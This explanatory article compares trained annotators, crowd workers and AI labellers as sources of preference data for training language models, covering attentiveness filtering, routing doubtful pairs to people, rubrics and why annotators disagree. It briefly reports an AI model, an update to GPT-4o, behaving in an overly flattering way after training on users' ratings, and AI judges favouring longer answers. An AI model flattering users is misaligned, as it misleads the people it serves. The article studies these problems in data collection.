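In one of their pairings μ was 0.74, so over 50 comparisons a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model about 37 times, a random clicker 25 times and someone halfway between them 31 times. Chance often shifts these counts by three or four, so the method can tell fully attentive users from random clickers more reliably than it can tell either group from the users in between. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then how attentive each one probably is. The developer then discards the choices of the least attentive users.

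Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users, using a reward model in place of careful judgement. They trained a language model directly on the comparisons, without PPO. Dropping the least attentive fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate against the model it started from by 1 to 6 percentage points in all four main tests. When both answers came from the same model, as they usually do in RLHF, filtering did not raise the win rate.

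Real users may be harder to sort than simulated ones. Someone who reads both answers carefully and prefers the weaker model's shorter ones would look just like someone who clicks at random, so the filter might remove minority preferences along with careless clicks. The simulation couldn't reveal this problem because all its attentive users' preferences came from the same reward model.

### Workers who save effort

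Workers paid per task earn more by deciding faster, and guessing is fastest. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which an employer pays for effort it cannot see. In the paper's model, an annotator judges a share η of comparisons carefully and chooses at random on the rest.

An employer could check annotators by having an expert repeat some of their work, but careful people also disagree about close pairs. Liu and colleagues calculate that, for three of the four preference datasets they examined, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator, even on optimistic assumptions. They point out that an employer who could afford this might as well have the experts do the labelling.

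They suggest showing annotators some comparisons twice. Careful annotators should usually make the same choice again, while guessers will do so only half the time.

Anthropic's agreement rate shows why repeating comparisons might help. Suppose careful workers agree with researchers 63% of the time. Under the model, a worker who guesses on one comparison in five would agree 60.4% of the time, and it would take thousands of expert checks to detect the difference reliably. If careful workers repeat their own choices 99% of the time, a generous assumption, the worker who sometimes guesses would repeat theirs 89% of the time. An employer who repeated 50 comparisons and flagged anyone who changed three or more answers would catch about nine in ten of these guessers and wrongly flag about one careful worker in 70.

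Repeated questions only detect random error, however. A worker who always picks the longer answer would pass perfectly.

Liu and colleagues also compare a fixed bonus for passing such checks with pay that rises steadily with the score. Both leave the employer worse off than if it could observe effort directly. With n checked comparisons, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for the rising pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its original size with the bonus and to 25% with the rising pay. These results come from theory and calculation, and the researchers did not test the schemes on paid annotators.

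Workers' accounts give the idea some support. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 73% of Mechanical Turk workers said bonuses would make them try harder, though some doubted that unfamiliar employers would pay. Minimum response times looked much less useful, since 41.5% said they did other things with the extra time. Repeated questions and reliable bonuses are fairly cheap, but they work best with people who stay long enough to build up a record, so a crowd managed this way starts to resemble a trained workforce.

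### Workers who use AI

Anthropic published its results in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A year later, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models when asked to summarise a text.

More recent figures are worse for Mechanical Turk. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey there and on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, with the same entry requirements. It flagged 83.7% of 49 Mechanical Turk participants for using language models, but only 8% of 50 on Prolific. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. The samples are small, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic's 2022 results are therefore weak evidence of the quality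 of data Mechanical Turk would provide now.

On Prolific too, nearly a third of around 800 users surveyed said they had used language models for some of their survey work, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Researchers may miss much of this use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey in which only 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds said they had noticed AI-written ones, though the share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience.

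Platforms reply that they can detect cheating. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's checker flagged all 125 surveys that chatbots had completed and none of the 124 that people had completed. However, the study's lead author works for Prolific, and a survey completed entirely by a chatbot may be easier to detect than one in which a person pasted a single chatbot answer.

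None of these studies measured AI use in preference comparisons. Workers may be less tempted to use a chatbot for these, because copying two long answers into one takes more effort than guessing. AI use would also be harder to detect. The tool used for *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, but choosing between two answers takes only a click. Trained annotators could also use chatbots, and the developer would then unknowingly pay human prices for AI labels, although a vendor can supervise its staff more closely than an open platform can.

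### Votes that reward style

Public votes have a different weakness, which is that developers can customise a model to appeal to voters. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high score for its Maverick model on Arena, then called LMArena, where it ranked second. The score came from an experimental chat version that Meta had not released, whose answers tended to be long, chatty and full of emojis. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters. It published more than 2,000 of the contests and reported that style and tone had been an important factor. The version Meta released ranked far lower when LMArena added it.

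The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the drop in rank doesn't measure how much voters cared about emojis. Arena can also adjust its rankings statistically for length and formatting, and a developer could do something similar with its users' choices, but this only corrects for features that someone has thought to measure. Flattery is harder to count than emojis, and in the same month OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' ratings. A developer can tell trained annotators to ignore charm and length, even if they don't always manage it, but it can't give such instructions to people who are voting for what they like.

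## Why some developers let AI models label most comparisons

Some developers think most comparisons need neither a trained annotator nor a crowd worker, because one answer is often plainly better and any good language model would choose it. They can let an AI model label those pairs and use people only for the ones where people would do better than the model. The choice between trained annotators and crowd workers then matters less, because people label only a small share of the comparisons.

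AI labellers also don't get tired or click at random to save time, and they can relabel the whole dataset if the developer changes its guidelines. Researchers call training on such labels reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used an AI judge so that it could compare many ways of choosing which pairs to label, though its stated goal was "not to fully replace" human judgements. It is hard to identify the pairs that people would label better than an AI.

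### Sending doubtful cases to people

One method is to use people's labels only when the AI model's confidence is low. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), on fact-checking rather than preference comparisons. An AI model searched the web and judged whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the majority verdict. When 62% or fewer of the runs agreed, they instead used the majority verdict of people recruited on Prolific.

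The model alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, and the people alone judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 doubtful sentences, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the model only 60.5%. Combining the two raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the people could see the web evidence the model had found. When they could also see its verdict and confidence, they relied on the model too much.

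The researchers had not selected these workers for skill at fact-checking, so even lightly vetted people can improve on an AI model if they judge the cases where its confidence is low. But the possible gain is limited because this method never sends the model's confident mistakes to a person, and judging from the figures, those were just over half of its mistakes. Even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

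*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed at Microsoft, that routes only some preference comparisons to people. GPT-4o first labels every pair. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores both answers in each pair. If the answer GPT-4o chose scores much higher than the other, the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. A small or negative gap suggests a mistake or a hard pair. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps, and people label the pairs with the next-lowest gaps.

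The researchers trained the next reward model on these human labels, copied several times to give them more weight, and on the AI labels with large gaps. They left out many of the uncertain labels in between. They repeated this cycle several times on a quarter of the data, then used the last reward model to label the whole dataset.

On Anthropic's crowd-labelled conversations, GPT-4o's accuracy was 74.7%, and adding human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy to 89.6%. On a dataset of summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. When people labelled the same number of random pairs in the Anthropic data, accuracy rose by only about a sixteenth as much.

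The method depended on both the human labels and how it used them. After five rounds on the Anthropic data, the full method reached 87.7% in a separate test, compared with 75.7% without human labels. With human labels, but without repeating them or dropping the uncertain AI labels, it reached 75.8%, evidently because a few good labels can have little effect when mixed with many bad ones.

Xu and colleagues also trained a chat model directly on the finished labels, without PPO. It beat its starting model 58.1% of the time, against 55.7% for a model trained on human labels alone and 49.2% for one trained on AI labels alone. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged these contests.

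Because the targeted human labels came from the existing datasets, the experiment does not show how well annotators would do if most of the pairs they saw were hard. The accuracy figures are also far above the 67–74% that Anthropic's reward model reached on its crowd workers' choices, so the labels in this test were probably cleaner than the crowd workers' original ones.

A small set of labels may also suit some training methods better than others. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) extended a small labelled set using a simple classifier that took a language model's internal activations as input. With one training algorithm, people preferred the resulting model to one trained on 100 times as many original labels, but with another that was more sensitive to labelling errors, they preferred the model trained on more original labels.

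### Extending a small set of human labels

Routing divides the pairs between people and AI models. In human-guided curation, people's choices also guide how the AI models label the rest. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Skywork-Reward-V2* to clean up 40 million comparisons that the company Skywork AI had gathered from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the comparisons contained prompts or answers written by AI models.

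In the first stage, AI models described each pair: the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, which qualities a user would want, and how to judge the answers. Fewer than 20 trained annotators then checked a small set of pairs and corrected these descriptions. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have an AI model run any code. They could consult chatbots but had to make the final choice themselves.

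The researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones. For each pair the model got wrong, they took eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. When it got a pair right, they took fewer similar pairs the higher its confidence was. Several AI models then labelled the new pairs by vote, using similar human-verified pairs as examples. The researchers repeated this process eight times and collected roughly a million pairs.

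The second stage used no human annotators. The researchers trained another reward model only on human-verified pairs and used it to check the labels of the remaining comparisons. A label had to match that model's output and that of either the first-stage reward model or the AI labellers. About 26 million pairs remained at the end.

The annotators made 2,000 to 3,000 choices a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 100,000 choices, or one for every 400 pairs in the collection.

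The largest resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. When the researchers reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added those pairs too, the 8-billion-parameter model's average rose to 88.6. On a private test, it agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

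Human checking accounted for much of the improvement. AI filtering alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points in the first round, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Liu and colleagues then compared eight rounds with and without human guidance, using an earlier version of the dataset.

| Curation over eight rounds | Discarded pairs left out | Discarded pairs added with labels reversed |
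|---|---|---|
| AI models only | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| AI models with human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The way the annotators worked also affected the reward model's score, which started at 71.0. The same people labelled three similar sets of pairs. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. Their labels raised it by 1.1 points when they also had the AI-written descriptions, and by 3.2 when they followed the full procedure, which included search engines and chatbots. A developer might therefore gain more by giving its annotators better tools than by replacing them, though the researchers did not try the procedure with crowd workers.

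Liu and colleagues say that fully automatic curation did not give satisfactory results. But they could not afford to use the newest reasoning models for it on a large scale, so human guidance may add less with current models.

### From choosing answers to writing rubrics

If AI models make the comparisons, experts can spend their time writing rubrics for the models to follow, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters who writes the rubrics. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no questions for each of 1,147 prompts without seeing the answers. Two people worked separately, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

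The answers were deliberately hard to compare. In many pairs, the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, had neater formatting, or sounded more confident. AI judges chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human-written one.

| AI judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
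| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. Under the human-written rubric, an answer that asks for the rate scores higher. The AI-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a figure scores higher. The judge could apply either rubric, but the one it wrote left out the most important criterion, which was asking for the missing rate.

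AI companies have spent billions of dollars to have professionals define good work in their fields, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The feature describes a project at Mercor, a training-data vendor, in which several hundred people wrote example questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results.

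Experts may not have to write every rubric themselves. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI model propose criteria that separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones in about 36,600 existing comparisons. The model also wrote plausible but inferior answers as harder test cases. For each new prompt, the system selected six criteria from the resulting collection.

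An AI judge using these criteria scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% using the human rubrics and 59.0% using rubrics it wrote itself. On safety questions, it scored 83.8% with these criteria and 92.5% with the human rubrics. The criteria came from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences that also supplied some of RubricBench's pairs, although Sun and colleagues removed examples with overlapping text. Comparisons are therefore still useful to a developer that wants rubrics, because an AI model can learn the criteria from them.

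Expert examples may help for the same reason. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that samples of expert human writing mattered when an AI system learned rubrics for judging writing. Weak AI judges could not tell the experts' work from a model's.

Rubrics can also lose information that a comparison would capture. For *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had prompted the AI model to write at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. The lawyers' comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with that order, where 1 is a perfect match. Their rubric scores had an average correlation of only 0.150 and took more than twice as long to produce.

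The gap was smaller for individual judgements, where comparisons favoured the intended answer 66.9% of the time and rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. The result also depends on the particular rubrics and on quality differences the researchers created by prompting. But it suggests that experts notice things they would not think to list, which is the reason Anthropic gave for collecting comparisons.

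### Do AI labellers pass on their biases?

The main objection to AI labelling is that the models learned from people and from other models, and may pass on the biases of both. RubricBench gives some support for this. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the better answer less often than chance, so it must have favoured something in the worse answers. But Zhang and colleagues chose many of the pairs because their surface features were misleading, and they did not report how often people would choose correctly without a rubric.

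AI labellers can also agree with each other more often than human annotators do. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, built a Chinese preference dataset with AI labels and checked 300 of its pairs. Six AI models agreed with one another 90–96% of the time, while three doctoral students agreed 77–80% of the time. The models may share the same biases. The students may also have made more random errors, since each of them agreed with GPT-4 more often than with either of the other students.

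Shared bias is a particular problem for routing. Suppose GPT-4o consistently prefers longer answers. A reward model trained on its labels will learn the same preference and give longer answers much higher scores. The mistaken labels will then have large score gaps, so the method will treat them as reliable and won't send them to people. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the labels with large gaps, but these checks cover less than 0.1% of the data. They might reveal that the AI model has misunderstood the task, but probably not that it slightly favours length. Checking a larger random sample of the labels with large gaps would be more likely to reveal such a bias.

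Some biases in AI labels are easy to correct. Many AI models favour an answer for its position, whether first or second, so Jin and colleagues had each pair labelled in both orders and averaged the scores. Liu and colleagues noticed strong biases in individual AI labellers, so they combined the votes of several. But voting helps only if the models have different biases, and the high agreement in *TaP* gives some reason to doubt that they do.

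A stronger reply is to check AI labels against human ones. When Liu and colleagues sampled the results of their second stage, people agreed with 86% of the labels it had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. When two older reward models did the filtering together, the figures were 71% and 60%. This is good evidence that human-verified pairs can be used to correct AI labels on many pairs that people never see. But the annotators who verified those pairs worked from AI-written guidelines, and may have missed some of the same things as the models.

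Another response is to give the judges human-written rubrics, which raised every judge in the table to over 80%. Even with rubrics, the judges sometimes identified an answer as breaking an essential criterion but still chose it because it was better explained.

These replies all depend on having some people whose judgement the developer trusts more than the AI model's. AI labelling reduces the number of people needed but gives each of them more influence. The Skywork project had about 400 pairs for every human choice, so a bias shared by fewer than 20 annotators could spread through millions of labels. Developers who rely on AI labelling therefore have reason to select and train their few annotators carefully.

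## How far trained annotators and crowd workers disagree

The choice between trained annotators and crowd workers matters only if the two groups would label the same pairs differently. Testing this requires a dataset in which both groups judged the same pairs and the publisher kept each person's answer. Such datasets are scarce. Jha (2026) tried four for *Whose Gold?* and could use only two.

The larger collection is MultiPref (2024), which has 10,461 comparisons of answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts labelled each comparison on a five-point scale, with a tie in the middle.

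The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons, counting a tie as a third label. With only two people in each group, a split leaves no majority, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers gave the same label and the two experts did too. The two groups' labels differed on 23.6% of these comparisons. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

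Jha calls 9.2% a floor because requiring unanimity selects easier items. Two people are most likely to agree when one answer is plainly better, so excluding split votes removes many of the close pairs, where the groups might differ more.

But the figure also depends on the denominator. There were opposite winners on 9.2% of 2,885 comparisons, or about 265. Counting every split as a tie gives a rate of 2.5% over the whole dataset, because the same 265 or so comparisons are divided by a larger total. Breaking splits in favour of answer A instead gives 29.8%.

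Some of the 265 reversals would have happened even if the groups had identical tastes. If 80% of experts and 80% of non-experts preferred answer A in every comparison, two people chosen at random would both pick A 64% of the time and both pick B 4% of the time. A pair of experts and a pair of non-experts would both be unanimous in 46% of comparisons, and in 11% of those the two pairs would choose opposite answers by chance. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so this isn't an estimate for MultiPref, but the chance rate need not be small.

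If two experts and two crowd workers split two against two, and their group makes no difference, the experts should be on one side and the crowd workers on the other a third of the time. Jha doesn't report how many comparisons split two against two, so it is unclear how much of the 9.2% reflects a difference between experts and crowd workers.

The other dataset, MT-Bench, adds to this doubt. Its authors and a group of recruited experts labelled some of the same pairs. On the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, their labels differed 30.5% of the time, and they named opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Neither group consisted of crowd workers, yet they disagreed about as much as MultiPref's two groups.

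MultiPref's experts were also not trained the way Meta's annotators were. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that all 189 MultiPref annotators came from Prolific and that the dataset's creators judged expertise by education. Jha's result therefore mostly shows whether better-educated online workers choose differently, and is weak evidence of how months of practice with a developer's guidelines would affect annotators' choices.

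### A test with trained annotators

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, describe a smaller, more direct test. It compared highly educated in-house annotators who had been through several rounds of training with people hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of answers from a Chinese language model, on subjects that included general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and could rate the two answers in a pair as equal.

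| Groups compared | Comparisons | Different labels | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref: screened experts and crowd workers | 2,885, both groups unanimous | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| MT-Bench: authors and recruited experts | 246, both groups unanimous | 30.5% | 8.5% |
| Yan and colleagues: trained annotators and the public | 209 | 30% | 4.5% |

The two groups picked opposite winners on 4.5% of 209 pairs, or about nine pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. When the groups differed, usually one picked a winner and the other called a tie. They agreed 70% of the time, close to the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's screened annotators. The tasks were different, but a trained annotator and a member of the public may disagree only slightly more often than two trained annotators do.

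The gap can be wider when the job is to apply written rules. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 US crowd workers classified texts using a codebook and agreed with the study's human coders consistently less than AI models did. This task resembles the guideline-following part of a trained annotator's job, though it differs from comparing answers.

Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4 label 85 pairs, which the company's staff had picked mainly because the two human groups had labelled them differently. GPT-4 agreed with the trained annotators on 64% of these pairs and with the public on 44%. The 64% is not comparable with the 70% from the first test, because the 85 pairs were chosen mainly for being contentious, but the paper's main text compares the two figures as if they showed that AI labels were further from the experts' than the public's were. On these 85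 pairs, GPT-4 was probably closer to the trained annotators than the public was.

Jha found the opposite in three newer open-weight models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. On comparisons where a model gave the same verdict in both answer orders, the three matched the crowd's majority more often than the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Across all comparisons the differences were smaller, and two of the three could not be distinguished from zero. Jha suggests that the models may have learned from crowd workers' preferences during training, but could not test this. A developer who replaces people with an AI labeller may therefore be favouring one group's preferences without knowing which group's.

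### Why a stable ranking says little about training data

Jha ranked MultiPref's six models by each group's labels and got the same order. The choice of annotators may still matter, because a model's rank depends on its average over thousands of comparisons, and a reversal that helps a model in one comparison can cancel one that hurts it in another.

Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. The ranking stayed the same, partly because some of the models were far apart. The largest gap between neighbours in the ranking was 11.1 points. The smallest was 0.8, and Jha calculates that this pair had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the comparisons at random, at least one model changed rank 28% of the time. With ten models spread over the same range, that chance rises to 86%, and with twenty a change is nearly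 certain.

Even if experts and crowd workers always ranked models in the same order, that would be weak evidence about how their labels would work as training data. Suppose experts reward accuracy, crowd workers reward friendliness, and one of six models is both the most accurate and the friendliest. Both groups would rank it first, but a reward model trained on the experts' labels would push the policy towards accuracy, while one trained on the crowd workers' labels would push it towards friendliness. Jha expects the disagreement between groups to carry over to reward models, but calls this a conjecture because only AI judges used such labels in the experiments.

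### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, for which roughly 1,000 workers hired through Scale AI rated answers. Not counting cases where everyone's preference was at most slight, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's. Three of the researchers then read 50 of these disagreements from each dataset and noted every likely cause.

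Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting was a factor in 20% and 32%, and an unclear request in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in the answers were a factor in only 14% and 24%. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists things to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. People who like short answers will choose the second, and it is hard to see how an expert could prove them wrong.

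Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from taste rather than mistakes, which may be too strong. They inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators, so a careless click on a pair that also differed in length would look like a preference about length. They also agreed moderately with one another about the causes, with a kappa of about 0.59.

The wording of the task also matters. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), changing the question altered the labels about as much as changing the annotator did. Thirty-three graduate students labelled 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's crowd-labelled data twice, once by rating each answer separately and once by choosing between the two. When choosing, with "no preference" as a third option, two students gave the same label 59% of the time. A student's ratings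 matched that same student's choice only 60% of the time.

Most of the pairs that caused sharp disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other, so Dsouza and Kovatchev think few pairs are ambiguous to everyone. But they deliberately left "quality" undefined, and defining it would probably have made the students more consistent.

Research on summaries suggests that some disagreements have an answer that people can find. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe summary comparisons that OpenAI collected. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% after discussing them. Some had presumably missed a detail that a colleague pointed out, although a confident colleague can also persuade people without being right. Gooding and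 Mansoor also cite earlier studies in which crowd workers' ratings of summaries did not correlate with experts' ratings, a much larger gap than any reported above.

In the same data, 22 people split evenly between two summaries of a post about a road trip, and another pair had 22 votes for the same summary. To see which kind of pair was more useful, Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons with different levels of agreement. The set with mixed levels of agreement produced the most accurate model, and the set with the lowest agreement produced by far the least accurate.

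The model trained on the highest-agreement set tracked experts' ratings of factual consistency well, but it was worse than the mixed-set model at scoring how well a summary was organised and whether it covered the important points. Easy pairs often contain an obvious fault, so a developer who keeps only the comparisons everyone agrees on may lose information about subtler qualities.

### Reward models treat contested pairs as settled

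In principle, the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers reflects how annotators split between them. But the model also has to score answers that weren't in its training data, and for those it would have to predict disagreement from the text alone.

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models cannot tell contested pairs from agreed ones. They treated a larger gap between two answers' scores as a sign that the choice was more settled. They then measured AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Those trained on every individual label scored 0.44 and 0.49. All four scores are slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

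A different kind of reward model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's ratings from 1 to 5, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner. When annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the average gap was still 1.34. It fell to 0.86 only when most of them called a tie.

AI judges also picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. On MultiPref, one judge did so in 73.8% of the contested pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones. Replacing people with AI labels would therefore not have shown the developer which pairs were contested.

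As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. An answer that some people love and others dislike gets a wide range. This raised the AUROC on MultiPref to 0.62 without making the model less accurate at predicting which answer people preferred. The best version on HelpSteer2 reached 0.65. Both models are well short of reliable, but a developer could use these models to find pairs that need more labels or a clearer rule.

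Training annotators solves the problem differently, by reducing the number of contested pairs. If guidelines tell everyone to prefer the short answer about necklaces, annotators will agree and the large gap in scores will look justified, even though some users will still want the long answer.

### Experts take shortcuts too

People with more knowledge do not necessarily use it on every comparison. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied how researchers judged AI-written answers to scientific questions in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. One dataset held 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and the other held 169 comparisons by 31 annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them. Both groups could open the sources that the answers cited.

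The annotators in the smaller dataset and the researchers in the larger one both preferred answers that drew on a wider variety of sources but contained fewer citations overall. The annotators also favoured longer answers. An increase of one standard deviation in an answer's length, relative to the other answer, was associated with a 21.4-point higher chance of winning. The researchers showed no clear preference for length.

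Noticing how many sources an answer lists is much quicker than reading them, and Hou and colleagues warn that experts are not immune to "lazy or heuristic assessments" of citations. However, their results are correlations. Someone who had read every source might also prefer a varied list, and longer answers may have contained more useful material. The annotators in the smaller dataset did penalise answers whose citations failed to match their reference lists, which is a sensible check. The study therefore gives reason to suspect that experts take shortcuts, but it doesn't establish how common this is.

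Experts also disagree when they don't have enough information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed nearly 61,000 judgements by 186 doctors on whether chatbot answers met particular criteria. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases, mostly over borderline answers. Differences in leniency between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements.

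Missing context or ambiguous wording in the prompt more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. These two factors explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better prompts would not remove most of it. But a developer who wants doctors to agree more often could start by giving them more information about the patient, which may be cheaper than recruiting more skilled doctors.

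### Three things a label can mean

If an expert and a crowd worker choose different answers, one of them has made a mistake only if there is a correct choice. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can have.

Under *extension*, annotators apply the developer's judgement to more cases than its staff have time for. The correct label is the one the developer would have given, and the developer can overrule any annotator who departs from it. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were training the model to their own preferences. Llama 2's entry tests also fit, since they required candidates to match the choices of Meta's team.

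Under *evidence*, annotators help the developer find out either a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive. The developer needs people who know the subject for facts, and either a representative sample or people who are good at judging what others think for a community's views. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 assistant in this category because its workers relied on their own understanding of "helpful" and "harmless".

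Under *authority*, annotators decide. Their choice counts because of whom they represent, just as a legislature's vote counts even for people who think it mistaken. Coyne argues that this requires a random or representative sample of the public and a developer that has agreed to accept the result.

High agreement between annotators is a good sign under extension, and under evidence when the question is factual. If annotators are supposed to represent a divided public, high agreement should worry the developer, because selection or training may have removed the people who disagree.

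### A medical prompt

In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults in Bangalore transcripts of two chatbots giving advice on three cases. In one case, a 35-year-old man had a cough, a runny nose and a slight fever. One chatbot recommended rest, fluids and steam, with paracetamol if the fever rose, and the other recommended five days of antibiotics. The other cases were about childhood diarrhoea and headaches. Most participants said they would accept the advice of the chatbot that went against clinical guidelines in at least two of the three cases. Doctors in India often prescribe antibiotics for viral infections, so the treatment they chose would have been familiar to many of them.

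If the label is evidence about which treatment works, the expert's label is better. Antibiotics don't cure colds, and taking them needlessly helps bacteria become resistant. Adding more lay annotators would make the majority label more likely to be wrong. The majority of 101 people judging independently will be right about 98% of the time if each has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

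Extension gives the same result if the developer's policy is to follow clinical guidelines. A trained annotator who knows the policy will choose rest and fluids, and the developer can treat votes for antibiotics as errors. But if the policy is wrong, the labels that follow it will be wrong too.

The public's authority to decide which treatment is right is hard to defend. A vote cannot make antibiotics work, and the resistance they cause also harms people who had no vote. A representative group might reasonably decide how readily a chatbot should give medical advice at all, but that is a separate question.

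Lay people can still supply evidence that doctors lack about whether patients will understand and accept medical advice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people and five doctors rated chatbots' medical answers. The lay people rated all the chatbots about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that doctors considered more accurate tended to be harder for lay people to understand. With so few raters, this is only weak evidence for asking doctors about accuracy and patients about clarity.

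A little information can also reduce the disagreement between the two groups. Raghunath and colleagues showed another 100 people a version in which the chatbot first explained that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and that the common cold isn't one. Preferences shifted towards the guideline treatment among people both with and without degrees. Part of the original disagreement therefore came from missing knowledge, which brief instructions to crowd workers might also have supplied.

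### A political prompt

If a user asks who won the 2020 US presidential election, one response might say that Joe Biden won, while another might decline to discuss a politically contested subject. Coyne uses the choice between answering and refusing as an example of a question for the public.

Evidence can rule out some answers. Biden won, so an answer that named Donald Trump would be wrong however many annotators preferred it. But neither of these two answers contains a false statement, and an expert could not decide whether a chatbot ought to refuse just by knowing more about elections.

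Under extension, the developer decides which answer is correct. If its policy is to state official results, trained annotators will choose the first answer, and crowd workers who choose the second will break a rule they may never have seen. If the developer changes its policy to avoid the subject, the crowd workers' labels become the correct ones, although nothing about the election has changed. The trained annotators' labels are better only in that they are more useful to a developer with the first policy.

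Coyne recommends authority for such cases, because a chatbot's refusal to discuss an election affects the public, not just its developer. A representative panel would make the decision, and a 60–40 split would be a result to act on rather than a fault in the data. Testing panel members for agreement with the developer would defeat the purpose of letting the panel decide.

A serious objection is that a plain fact should not need a vote, and that users may take a refusal as a sign that the result is in doubt. Although the question of who won has a correct answer, whether a chatbot should say so also depends on what people think chatbots are for.

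### Who counts as the public

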